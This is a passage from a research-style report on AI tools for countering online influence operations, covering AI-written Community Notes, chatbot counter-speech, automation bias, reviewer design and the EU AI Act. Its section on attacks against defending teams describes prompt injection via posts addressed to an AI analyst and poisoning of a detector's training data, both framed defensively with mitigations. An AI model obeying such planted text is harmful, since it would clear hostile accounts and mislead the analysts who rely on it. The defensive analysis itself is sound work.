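Community Notes, the system X uses to add context to posts, provides the best field evidence on AI-assisted answers. Volunteers propose short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also proposed notes. Raters see these labelled as AI-written, and human ratings still determine which notes appear.

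Three studies compared how often X showed AI-written and human-written notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all 423,915 notes from seven months, of which AI wrote 31,464. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, also examined "collaborative" notes, introduced by X in February 2026, which an AI model drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions.

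| Study | AI notes shown | Human notes shown | Collaborative notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | 18.0% | 8.9% | – |
| Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% | – |
| De and colleagues | 14.1% | 9.0% | 1.8% |

The results conflict partly because the notes competed under different conditions. Across X as a whole, people can write notes on any post, while AI writers choose from posts that users have already questioned. In Li and Bakker's experiment, the AI had to wait for users to question a post before it could write a note. Where a post had both kinds of note, the human note came earlier in 66% of cases, and human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. X's scoring formula penalises notes with few ratings.

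Individual ratings give a better idea of quality. Politically moderate raters scored Li and Bakker's AI notes about ten percentage points higher than human ones, and the advantage was smaller among raters nearer either political extreme. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note scored higher in 54.4% of the rest, a real but modest advantage.

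The AI's most distinctive fault was correcting posts that needed no correction. Raters called the note unnecessary in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The AI also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which is a serious limitation against operators who fake audio and video.

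In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the AI writer they run for X's parent company, SpaceXAI. In June 2026 it produced 52% of the notes X showed, using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. It saves ratings partly by checking early reactions every minute and deleting notes that seem likely to fail. People still make the final decision on which notes appear, but software strongly influences which ones they get to judge. The developers also trained the system to predict what raters will find helpful, which is not quite the same as what is true.

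Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible Community Notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. This concentration creates a risk of repeated mistakes. The rating stage is also open to attack. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that 5% to 20% of raters could strategically suppress helpful notes, so an influence operation with enough accounts might prevent corrections of its own claims from being shown.

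The poor result for collaborative notes is the most relevant to human-machine teaming, because these notes involve the closest cooperation. Human feedback improved the drafts, but the typical collaborative note attracted only five raters, the minimum for a score, and only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back for the second. The posts may also have been harder or less popular, since 76.5% had no other proposed note. Still, asking volunteers to rate, comment and return used up their already scarce attention.

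Timing limits the effect of all three kinds of note. Miller and colleagues cite research in which a note reduced later reposts by 46%, but *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites findings that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. If both figures applied to the same post, the note would prevent 46% of the last 20%, or about 9% of the total. A note that appeared at the halfway point would prevent 23%. AI may help notes appear earlier, although R Street Institute found that AI and human notes both took about six hours to receive a verdict.

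### Chatbots and counter-speech

AI can also try to change someone's mind in conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked them to explain their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

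This is strong evidence that facts can persuade committed believers when someone addresses their particular reasons. It is less informative about breaking news. The model could draw on years of published material about well-known conspiracy theories, but nobody has yet published anything about a recording that appeared an hour ago.

Results are weaker for counter-speech, the practice of replying publicly to harmful posts. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, ran a field experiment with 2,664 X users who had posted hateful content. Some received a reply tailored to their post by a language model, some received a standard message, and a control group received nothing. Standard messages warning of consequences reduced hate speech, while the tailored AI replies did not and may have increased it.

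Other experiments report more favourable results but measure different outcomes. *Contextualized Counterspeech* (2024) reports, based partly on ratings by recruited judges, that replies adapted to a Reddit community and user could outperform generic AI replies in some respects. A reply that a judge finds persuasive may still annoy the person who receives it. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) likewise treats ratings of qualities such as empathy and persuasiveness as judgements about the text rather than measures of its effect.

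Factual accuracy is another problem. In *Debunking with Dialogue*, Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral to counter conspiracy theories using strategies from psychology. The replies were often generic, repetitive or superficial, and the models frequently made up facts, sources or figures. Newer models probably do better, but even one invented figure in an official correction would give the attackers an easy way to discredit it.

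For now, AI seems more useful for helping people write counter-speech than for sending it automatically, because writers can discard a bad draft before anyone else sees it. The Bavarian research institute bidt suggests that such tools may particularly help people who are unsure how to respond.

### Using persuasive AI on one's own public

A government could have AI agents argue with its own citizens wherever a hostile campaign appears. The main arguments for this are speed and scale. Attackers can produce hundreds of versions of a claim in an hour, more than human staff can answer. If the government stays silent, some people may hear only the attackers' version. A chatbot can also answer one person's particular doubt, which a press release cannot.

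The objection is that this would also be manipulation, by an institution with far more power over its citizens than a foreign troll has. A government may benefit from the beliefs it promotes, especially before an election. Even accurate messages can mislead if they leave out inconvenient facts. Tailoring messages also requires surveillance, because software has to examine people's past comments to select the argument that will persuade them. Schroeder and colleagues call defensive agents "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure" because a government could use them to suppress dissent or help incumbents.

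One proposed condition is that defenders disclose who is sending a message and why, as van Diggelen and colleagues ask. An automated reply might begin, "This is an automated message from the election commission. Its purpose is to correct a false claim about polling hours." Readers could then take the sender's interests into account, and journalists and opposition parties could hold the commission to what it said. Disclosure also rules out messages that persuade only people who don't know the government sent them.

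Some people distrust the government so much that they would reject even a true correction with its name on it. Hiding the sender would be a poor solution, since discovery would confirm their suspicions. A local doctor or an independent election observer might reach them better by speaking in their own name, but it would also be manipulation if the government secretly paid that person.

Disclosure is necessary but not sufficient, because a clearly labelled message can still be one-sided or arrive so often that it crowds out other voices. Schroeder and colleagues also want independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as a manipulative campaign, and a rule that agents act only where someone has verified manipulation. They prefer precisely targeted messages to a large number of them, because a flood of official AI messages could drive people out of the conversation just as a hostile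 flood does. Defenders would probably lose a contest of volume anyway, since they can't use the deception and outrage that help malicious messages spread. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) recommends human review, limits on profiling and a way to opt out.

People who put a question to an official chatbot have chosen the conversation, unlike people who receive an unexpected reply to a political post. The subject also matters, because an electoral commission can state polling hours with authority, while whether to send weapons to Ukraine is for citizens to argue about. A government can therefore defend a labelled service that answers questions about checkable facts, but not unsolicited, personalised persuasion about politics, particularly when the field evidence for tailored replies is so poor.

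### One incident, from alert to answer

Suppose it is 16:00 on the day before an election in an EU country. Software alerts the national defence unit to 60 accounts sharing a recording. In it, someone claiming to be a police officer says that polling stations in a port town will close at 18:00 instead of 21:00 because of a bomb threat.

| Minutes after the alert | Step | What AI does | Who decides |
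|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Open a case | Groups the copies and estimates their reach | Duty analyst |
| 5–20 | Check the claim | Transcribes the recording and finds the earliest copy | Election commission's duty officer, after calling the police |
| 20–25 | Choose the answers | Lists the options and their likely audiences | Head of the defence unit |
| 25–40 | Publish a correction | Drafts it in both local languages | Election commission's spokesperson |
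| 25–55 | Label or slow the recording | Collects links to every copy | Platform's duty manager |
| 40–140 | Review the accounts | Assembles the evidence on each one | Senior analyst, with two colleagues |
| 140–200 | Remove fake accounts | Matches the request to the platform's rules | Platform's duty manager |
| Following days | Hear complaints | Retrieves the evidence | Platform's complaints reviewer |
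| Following weeks | Consider public exposure | Drafts a timeline | Head of the defence unit, with a lawyer |
| Following months | Consider sanctions | Maps contractors and payments | EU governments in the Council |

The commission publishes the correction at 16:40. It gives the real closing time, says that the police know of no threat, and explains that the commission is responding to a fake recording. It doesn't blame Russia or anyone else, because nobody knows yet who made the recording and voters don't need to know. Checking with the police takes longer than any other step before publication, and a faster AI model would barely shorten it.

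Three analysts who spend five minutes on each account need 100 minutes to review all 60. If the head of the unit waited for them to finish before issuing the correction, it would appear at 18:20. A Community Note would be worth proposing too, but at the usual pace a decision on it would not come until about 22:00.

The platform's duty manager has to watch for copies posted to expose the recording as fake. If a local newspaper posts it under the headline "This is fake", software that slows the spread of every copy would also slow the newspaper's warning. The manager could exempt the newspaper and label the other copies with a link to the commission's correction.

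The analysts conclude that 48 accounts are fake and 12 belong to residents, including a taxi driver who was trying to warn passengers. The unit asks the platform to remove only the 48. But one of the 48 belongs to a retired harbour pilot who opened it that week and posted little except the recording. The platform sends him a statement of reasons, and he complains. If a reviewer takes three days to restore the account, the pilot will have been silenced on election day, so the unit should ask the platform beforehand to handle election complaints within hours.

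Each decision-maker also needs a deputy. If the commission's spokesperson doesn't answer the phone within five minutes, the deputy approves the text. If neither answers, the software keeps calling and does not publish the correction itself.

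## Keeping human oversight effective

In the port-town example, a named person approves every important step, from the correction to the account removals. Those approvals protect the taxi driver only if the analyst notices when the AI's evidence about him is wrong. An organisation can keep collecting approvals long after its analysts have stopped noticing such errors.

### How oversight fails while people still sign

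Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice from the software, for example by approving the removal of a genuine account. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alert. Omissions are harder to spot because they leave no record of a decision.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes how failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Both the operators and the organisation trusted the systems too much, since established practice was to default to the automated settings.

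People also reject good advice from machines, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Similarly, an analyst who has seen a detector mistake football fans for bots may dismiss its next warning about a real network.

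Alert fatigue makes this more likely. If bots were as rare as in the Moldovan Telegram data, only about 12% of the flags from hybrid late fusion would be correct. An analyst who dismissed every flag unread would be right about 88% of the time but would miss every bot. After a few hundred false alarms, analysts reasonably expect the next flag to be false. Telling them to concentrate therefore does little good, and the team has to send them fewer false alarms instead.

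Analysts who rely on an AI detector can gradually lose their skill. They learn to recognise fake accounts by judging accounts themselves and then finding out whether they were right. If they see the AI's verdict first, they mostly practise agreeing with it. After a year or two, the team may have nobody who can do the work without the detector or notice that it has become worse.

Responsibility can also become unclear when several people approve the same decision. The analyst may assume the engineers tested the detector, the engineers may assume the analyst will catch its mistakes, and the head of the unit may approve because the others already have. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's procedures tell staff to trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants, the cause of a bad decision lies with the leaders who set those procedures. Boardman and McNeish recommend clear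 lines of accountability for an AI system's effects, and a culture in which staff can report mistakes and any loss of control.

### How far people rely on AI in security decisions

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to decide and could not see the whole aircraft clearly.

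In most rounds, participants received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst after answering, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answers 23% of the time. The estimated probability of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Their explanation is that complete beginners distrust AI, people who know a little overestimate their understanding, and people who know more recognise its limits. If they are right, a defence unit shouldn't assume that a one-day introduction to AI will make its analysts more careful.

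The evidence for this curve is weaker than the sample size suggests. Switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so the curve measures reliance, not error. Only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so there are few real experts at the top of the scale. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five unhurried practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help.

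Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original study who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful look could settle the answer. Across all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the other group. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the other group, after adjusting for AI background, practice scores, age and sex.

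Military training may explain the difference, but this comparison can't establish that. The cadets took part three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI errors familiar, and all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries.

Both groups apparently rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably exaggerates their distrust. Only about half of the advice was correct, so the figure would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The number of trials suggests that the figure includes people whose first answer already matched the advice and so had nothing to change.

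Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the public hardly responded to the description. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Paying attention to testing is sensible in general, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets were trusting a label. Analysts need to know how often a detector is wrong about the kind of account they are judging, which they can't learn from a supplier's assurance that it is "extensively tested".

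### Checking facts with a model that is sometimes wrong

Fact-checking is closer to an influence analyst's work than identifying aircraft is. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Each worker judged 20 claims with one of five kinds of help, with only 16 people in each group. The model, GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly.

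| Help | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Model's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Model's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

When the model was wrong, people did worse with its explanations than with no help. Participants often said that the explanation had looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the subject. Adding the Wikipedia passages did not reliably solve the problem, although people took the time to read them.

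With explanations, people judged 74% of all claims correctly, slightly less than the model's 78%. They followed the model into many of its mistakes and overruled it on some claims where it was right. A person working with a machine does not necessarily do better than the machine alone.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), reports a larger experiment. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT 3.5 correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it called four of the 20 true ones false and was unsure about 13. Seeing its fact checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, while seeing fact checks by humans made them better by 18 percentage points.

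Belief in a true headline fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT labelled it false. Belief in a false headline rose by about nine points when ChatGPT labelled it "unsure", perhaps because people took that to mean "possibly true". An analyst could similarly read "no evidence of coordination found" as clearing an account, when the software had lacked the data to detect coordination.

Both experiments used a model that is now several generations old. Current models make far fewer factual mistakes, but people may miss a larger share of those that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

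### Why calibrated trust is better than suspicion

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who trusts the system approves nearly all 1,000, while a suspicious reviewer challenges far more of them.

| | Trusting reviewer | Suspicious reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | 30 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 18 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
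| Errors left | 70 + 18 = 88 | 20 + 90 = 110 |

The suspicious reviewer catches far more of the AI's mistakes but introduces 90 new ones. Without a reviewer, the team would have made only 100 errors. A manager who counted only the mistakes each reviewer caught would wrongly conclude that the suspicious reviewer was better.

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. Suppose 800 of the recommendations concern posts in the national language, where the AI makes 20 mistakes, and the other 200 concern posts in a regional dialect, where it makes 80. A reviewer who knows this could be trusting about the national language and suspicious about the dialect. At the same rates as in the table, this reviewer would leave about 30 errors in the national language and 28 in the dialect. The total of 58 is an improvement because the reviewer knows where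 the AI is weak.

Leaving the national-language cases unreviewed would reduce errors further, to 48, because the trusting reviewer overturns more right recommendations than wrong ones in those cases. But then nobody would notice if the AI got worse in that language, so the team should still check a sample.

These totals treat all errors as equally bad. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations are to ban an account, and banning a genuine user is five times as bad as missing a hostile one. Each wrong recommendation the reviewer approves bans a genuine user, and each right one the reviewer overturns misses a hostile one.

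| Harm, counting a miss as 1 | Trusting reviewer | Suspicious reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations are bans | 70 × 5 + 18 = 368 | 20 × 5 + 90 = 190 |
| All recommendations are to leave accounts alone | 70 + 18 × 5 = 160 | 20 + 90 × 5 = 470 |

For bans, the suspicious reviewer now does much better, with 50 fewer wrongful bans but 72 more misses. That trade is worthwhile whenever a wrongful ban is more than 1.44 times as bad as a miss.

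The answer reverses when the AI recommends leaving accounts alone. If overturning that recommendation always means banning the account, the suspicious reviewer wrongly bans 90 accounts, and even the trusting reviewer does more harm than having no reviewer. With no reviewer, there would be 100 misses and a harm score of 100. A reviewer who doubts such a recommendation should therefore open an investigation instead of banning the account.

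Choosing a ratio of five is a value judgement that software can't make. A platform might choose a higher ratio just before an election. The head of the unit should write down the ratio and the reasons for it, so that analysts don't each apply their own.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Designers have often tried to prevent blind trust by making AI systems explain their advice. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Tim Miller (2023) argues that this often fails because people pay little attention to the explanations. Those who do read them can become overconfident, even when the explanations contain nothing useful.

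Miller uses the term "evaluative AI" for software that asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against it. Miller compares this software to an imaginary friend called Prudence, and contrasts it with another called Bluster, who always tells you what to do and then justifies it. For a suspected bot, evaluative AI might show that the account posts at all hours but has also argued about local bus timetables for six years, without giving a score or recommending a ban.

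Experiments on this idea have had mixed results. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), by Le, Miller and colleagues, people who saw evidence for and against each option made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than people who received recommendations, but they were also slightly more likely to reject help that was right. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no significant improvement when participants used personal characteristics to estimate how likely four people were to earn more than the median income.

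Le and colleagues showed some of the evidence automatically, whereas Kornowicz's participants had to press buttons to see it and made little use of it. The tasks also differed, so the buttons may not explain the whole difference, but a designer who believes the evidence matters should display it automatically.

The most relevant test so far is *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), by Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues. They recruited 489 people in Germany to report illegal posts on an imitation social network, and analysed data from 450. Participants had to choose the law that each post broke, such as Germany's provisions on hate speech or on incitement to crime. One group worked without AI, one received a single recommendation with a reason, and one saw arguments for and against several laws. Each participant with AI help handled one illegal post where the AI was right and one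 where it was wrong.

| | Single recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right law when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Chose the right law when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The arguments helped most when the AI's mistake was plausible, such as confusing incitement with hate speech. They helped less when the AI suggested something irrelevant, because people tended to notice such mistakes anyway. This is encouraging for influence defence, where a detector's worst mistakes are likely to be plausible, such as taking a protest group for a bot network.

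Which design is better depends on how often the AI is wrong. If these rates held elsewhere, arguments for and against would produce more correct decisions overall only if the AI were wrong more than about 14% of the time. Below that error rate, the small loss on the AI's many right answers would outweigh the large gain on its few wrong ones. That loss was not statistically significant, so the true break-even point could be much lower. In the older experiment by Si and colleagues, the break-even point was about 40%. A team that cares most about avoiding plausible but wrongful bans may prefer the arguments even below the break-even point.

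Although choices improved, independent raters found no reliable difference between the groups in how well people explained their reports. The arguments also didn't make people more lenient. When the AI suggested too broad a law, 91.7% of those who saw arguments chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw a recommendation, though this difference could be due to chance. The posts were illegal, so removal wasn't necessarily wrong. The experiment is weak evidence about wrongful reports because the researchers excluded people who reported harmless posts.

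Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when the person has time to explore the options. The time it adds is a reason to limit it to such decisions. If it made each review 32 seconds longer, using it for 600 flags a day would add more than five hours of work, enough to need about one more analyst. Using it only for the 120 cases that could lead to a ban, takedown or public accusation would add about an hour.

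Another approach is to make analysts record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Miller reports that such measures slightly reduced reliance on wrong advice in experiments but did not significantly improve overall performance, and participants liked them least. They may still be worth using on some cases to preserve skill, because analysts can't practise judging an account once they have seen the AI's answer.

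### Planted cases, rotation, second reviewers and appeals

A team can hide cases with known answers among the real ones. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans. The review by Lyell and Coiera gives some reason to expect this to help, since people checked more carefully when a system's accuracy varied. But none of the experiments above tested planted cases on analysts of influence operations.

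The planted cases should include correct recommendations that look doubtful, as well as wrong ones. If analysts get credit only for catching mistakes, they will learn to behave like the suspicious reviewer. The software has to remove every planted case before it reaches a platform, or a test could get somebody banned. Small tests give only rough results. An analyst who catches six of 20 planted mistakes may have a true catch rate of about 15% to 52%.

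Rotating analysts is meant to prevent boredom and loss of skill. For example, an analyst might spend four days a week checking AI recommendations and one investigating accounts from scratch. There is little evidence that rotation works in this field. Rotating analysts between tasks within one country is probably safer than moving them between countries, because specialists' judgement is valuable when they know the local politics and slang.

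A second reviewer helps only if the two work separately. If two suspicious reviewers with the error rates above must both object to overturn a recommendation, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will catch 64 of the 100 wrong recommendations and overturn only nine right ones, leaving 45 errors instead of 110. If the second reviewer copies the first, the team pays for two reviewers and still has 110 errors. The same joke or unfamiliar dialect may fool both reviewers, so the actual number of errors would be somewhere between 45 and 110.

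The rule for disagreements also matters. If all the recommendations are bans, 36 of those 45 errors are wrongful bans, more than the 20 that a single suspicious reviewer would leave. Letting either reviewer veto a ban would cut wrongful bans to four, but 171 hostile accounts would stay online. A veto makes sense for permanent bans of people who may be genuine, but much less for temporary slowdowns.

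Appeals correct only the mistakes that people notice and contest. Suppose 40% of the 70 users wrongly banned by the trusting reviewer appeal, and nine in ten of those appeals succeed. The platform would restore about 25 accounts and leave 45 people wrongly banned. Appeals don't find hostile accounts that the reviewer missed, but they do give the team a list of confirmed mistakes, which it can use to find where the detector is weak. The person who hears the appeal should examine the account before seeing the original recommendation, since otherwise the same misleading evidence may persuade them too.

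### How attackers can target the defending team

Attackers can exploit all of these weaknesses. They may want to hide their own accounts, but they also gain if defenders ban a genuine critic, because they can then tell a true story about censorship.

Mass false reports can make an innocent account look dangerous. If 200 accounts report the same journalist in ten minutes, a simple system will move her to the top of the queue, and a tired analyst may assume that so many people can't all be wrong. The team should audit its reporters and treat a group of linked reporters as one source. The number of reports should never trigger a penalty by itself. A sudden burst is also evidence about the people reporting, so software should open a second case on them.

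**Floods of alerts** use up analysts' time and encourage them to approve or dismiss cases without reading them. Software can group near-identical alerts so that an analyst judges 40 decoys as one case. The team can also reserve some staff for high-severity cases and set a minimum review time that stays the same however long the queue gets. Cases that nobody reaches should stay open, with a temporary measure or none in place, and software should not approve them automatically. The team should also consider what the flood might be meant to hide.

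Attackers can **poison training data** by corrupting the examples from which a detector learns. For instance, they might get many ordinary users of a minority language labelled as bots, so that the detector later flags other speakers of that language. A team can make this harder by recording where each label came from, limiting how much any one source can contribute and having people check a sample before retraining. It should also keep a set of carefully labelled accounts that never enter the training data. If a new version flags far more of one community's genuine accounts in that set than the old version did, the team can go back to the old one.

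**Text written to mislead an AI analyst** exploits the way language models read instructions and evidence in the same form. A post or profile might tell the software to treat the account as harmless. Designers should keep the text under investigation separate from the agent's instructions, but models can still confuse the two, so designers should also limit the damage. An agent with read-only access can't close a case or delete evidence, whatever a post tells it to do. A post's wording can't mislead a separate check that uses only posting times and account ages. Human analysts should be able to see the original post, because the AI's summary may leave out a message to the software that a person would find odd.

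Attackers can combine these methods, for example by flooding the queue on the day they submit false reports about a journalist. A team that relies on one tired analyst to stop every attack gives its opponents an obvious target. Teams should plan for the analyst to be overloaded and the AI to be wrong at the same time.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the summary in The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, intervene in its operation and stop it.

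The article is unusual because it names automation bias. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that providers must enable this awareness. But overseers who are aware of the bias may still fail to resist it, and the article sets no minimum share of mistakes that they must catch.

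For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some uses in law enforcement, migration and border control are exempt. Separate confirmation matters here for the same reason as in the two-reviewer example.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers little of the work in this field. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor operates them. A defence ministry's detector would therefore be exempt. The exclusion would not cover police use of the same tool in ordinary criminal investigations, and the tool could count as high-risk if officers used it to assess the reliability of evidence. Ordinary content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so platforms' duties to users come mainly from the Digital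 Services Act.

Even where Article 14 applies, its obligations have not yet begun. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force six days earlier. National Law Review reports that the amendment postponed the obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into regulated products.

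An exempt unit can write Article 14's requirements into its contracts, as it can with NATO's, but it would need to add its own figures, such as how many planted mistakes analysts must catch and how many correct recommendations they may overturn. Otherwise, a supplier could deliver a working stop button and a manual with a paragraph on automation bias, and the analysts might still approve the taxi driver's removal.

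## Testing whether the team works

Suppose a unit's analysts judge 70% of suspect accounts correctly on their own and 80% with advice from an AI system, while the AI alone judges 85% correctly. The advice helps the analysts, but they wrongly overrule the AI more often than they correct its mistakes. A test that compares the team only with people working alone can't show this.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a team achieves "human augmentation" if it does better than people alone, and "human-AI synergy" only if it also does better than the AI alone.

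### What experiments have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

The same researchers now use AI agents to find new experiments with generative AI, extract the results and repeat the calculation. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the results as of 26 October 2026, from 420 papers, few of which were in the earlier set.

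| Average difference (g) | Experiments of 2020–23 | Newer analysis, generative AI only |
|---|---|---|
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, teams did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The margins of error overlap, so the newer figure doesn't show that teams have got worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the older analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its 2022–23 studies. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the newer analysis tested the AI alone, so the other 397 could not have shown whether a team did worse than its AI.

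In the older experiments, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The team beat both when people were stronger (+0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was stronger (−0.54). One research group used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, teams will find it harder to beat both as models improve, and a unit should repeat its tests whenever it changes models.

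The type of task mattered too. Teams performed worse when making decisions (−0.27) but not when creating content (+0.19, which could be due to chance). Judging whether an account is fake is a decision, while drafting a correction is closer to creating content.

In more than 95% of the older systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job. In the newer analysis, teams that divided the labour did better on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for further experiments, because those teams may have differed in other ways.

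### Different mistakes are not enough

A human-machine team can outperform both of its members only if they make different mistakes and someone can tell which of them to believe. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) therefore includes the correlation between human and AI errors in its mathematical model of such teams. Three experiments on checking AI systems' output show that knowing which member to believe is the harder condition to meet.

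Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including signs of deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. On 12.7% of items, the majority verdict of three people was right and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong. A perfect selector, which picked the correct answer whenever the majority or Sonnet had it, would have scored 78.0%. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, ran a similar test with GPT-5-mini. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI system check facts in 1,918 AI-written sentences.

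| Study | People (majority) | AI alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 65.3% | On average 0.3 points below the better of the two |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |

All three combinations used confidence to choose between the human's answer and the AI's. In Xu and colleagues' test, the model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was little help in choosing. The fact-checking AI was better calibrated. It was unsure about 280 sentences, and on those it scored 60.5% while people scored 71.3%. Giving people those 280, about 15% of the total, raised overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

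When raters also saw the AI's search results and evidence, but not its verdict, the fact-checking combination reached 91.3%. This help stopped working as the raters gained practice, and more leading forms of help began to do harm, which a one-day trial would not have shown.

AI help can also remove the disagreement that makes a second opinion useful. Shi and colleagues found that people without help were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. People who saw three candidate answers from the model were right on 20.6%, although their overall accuracy hardly changed.

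Combining human and AI judgements works well in some fields. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining doctors and AI were more accurate than doctors or AI alone, because the two made different errors. La Gatta and colleagues also report a gain from combining human reports of bots with AI predictions.

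### Choosing what counts as better

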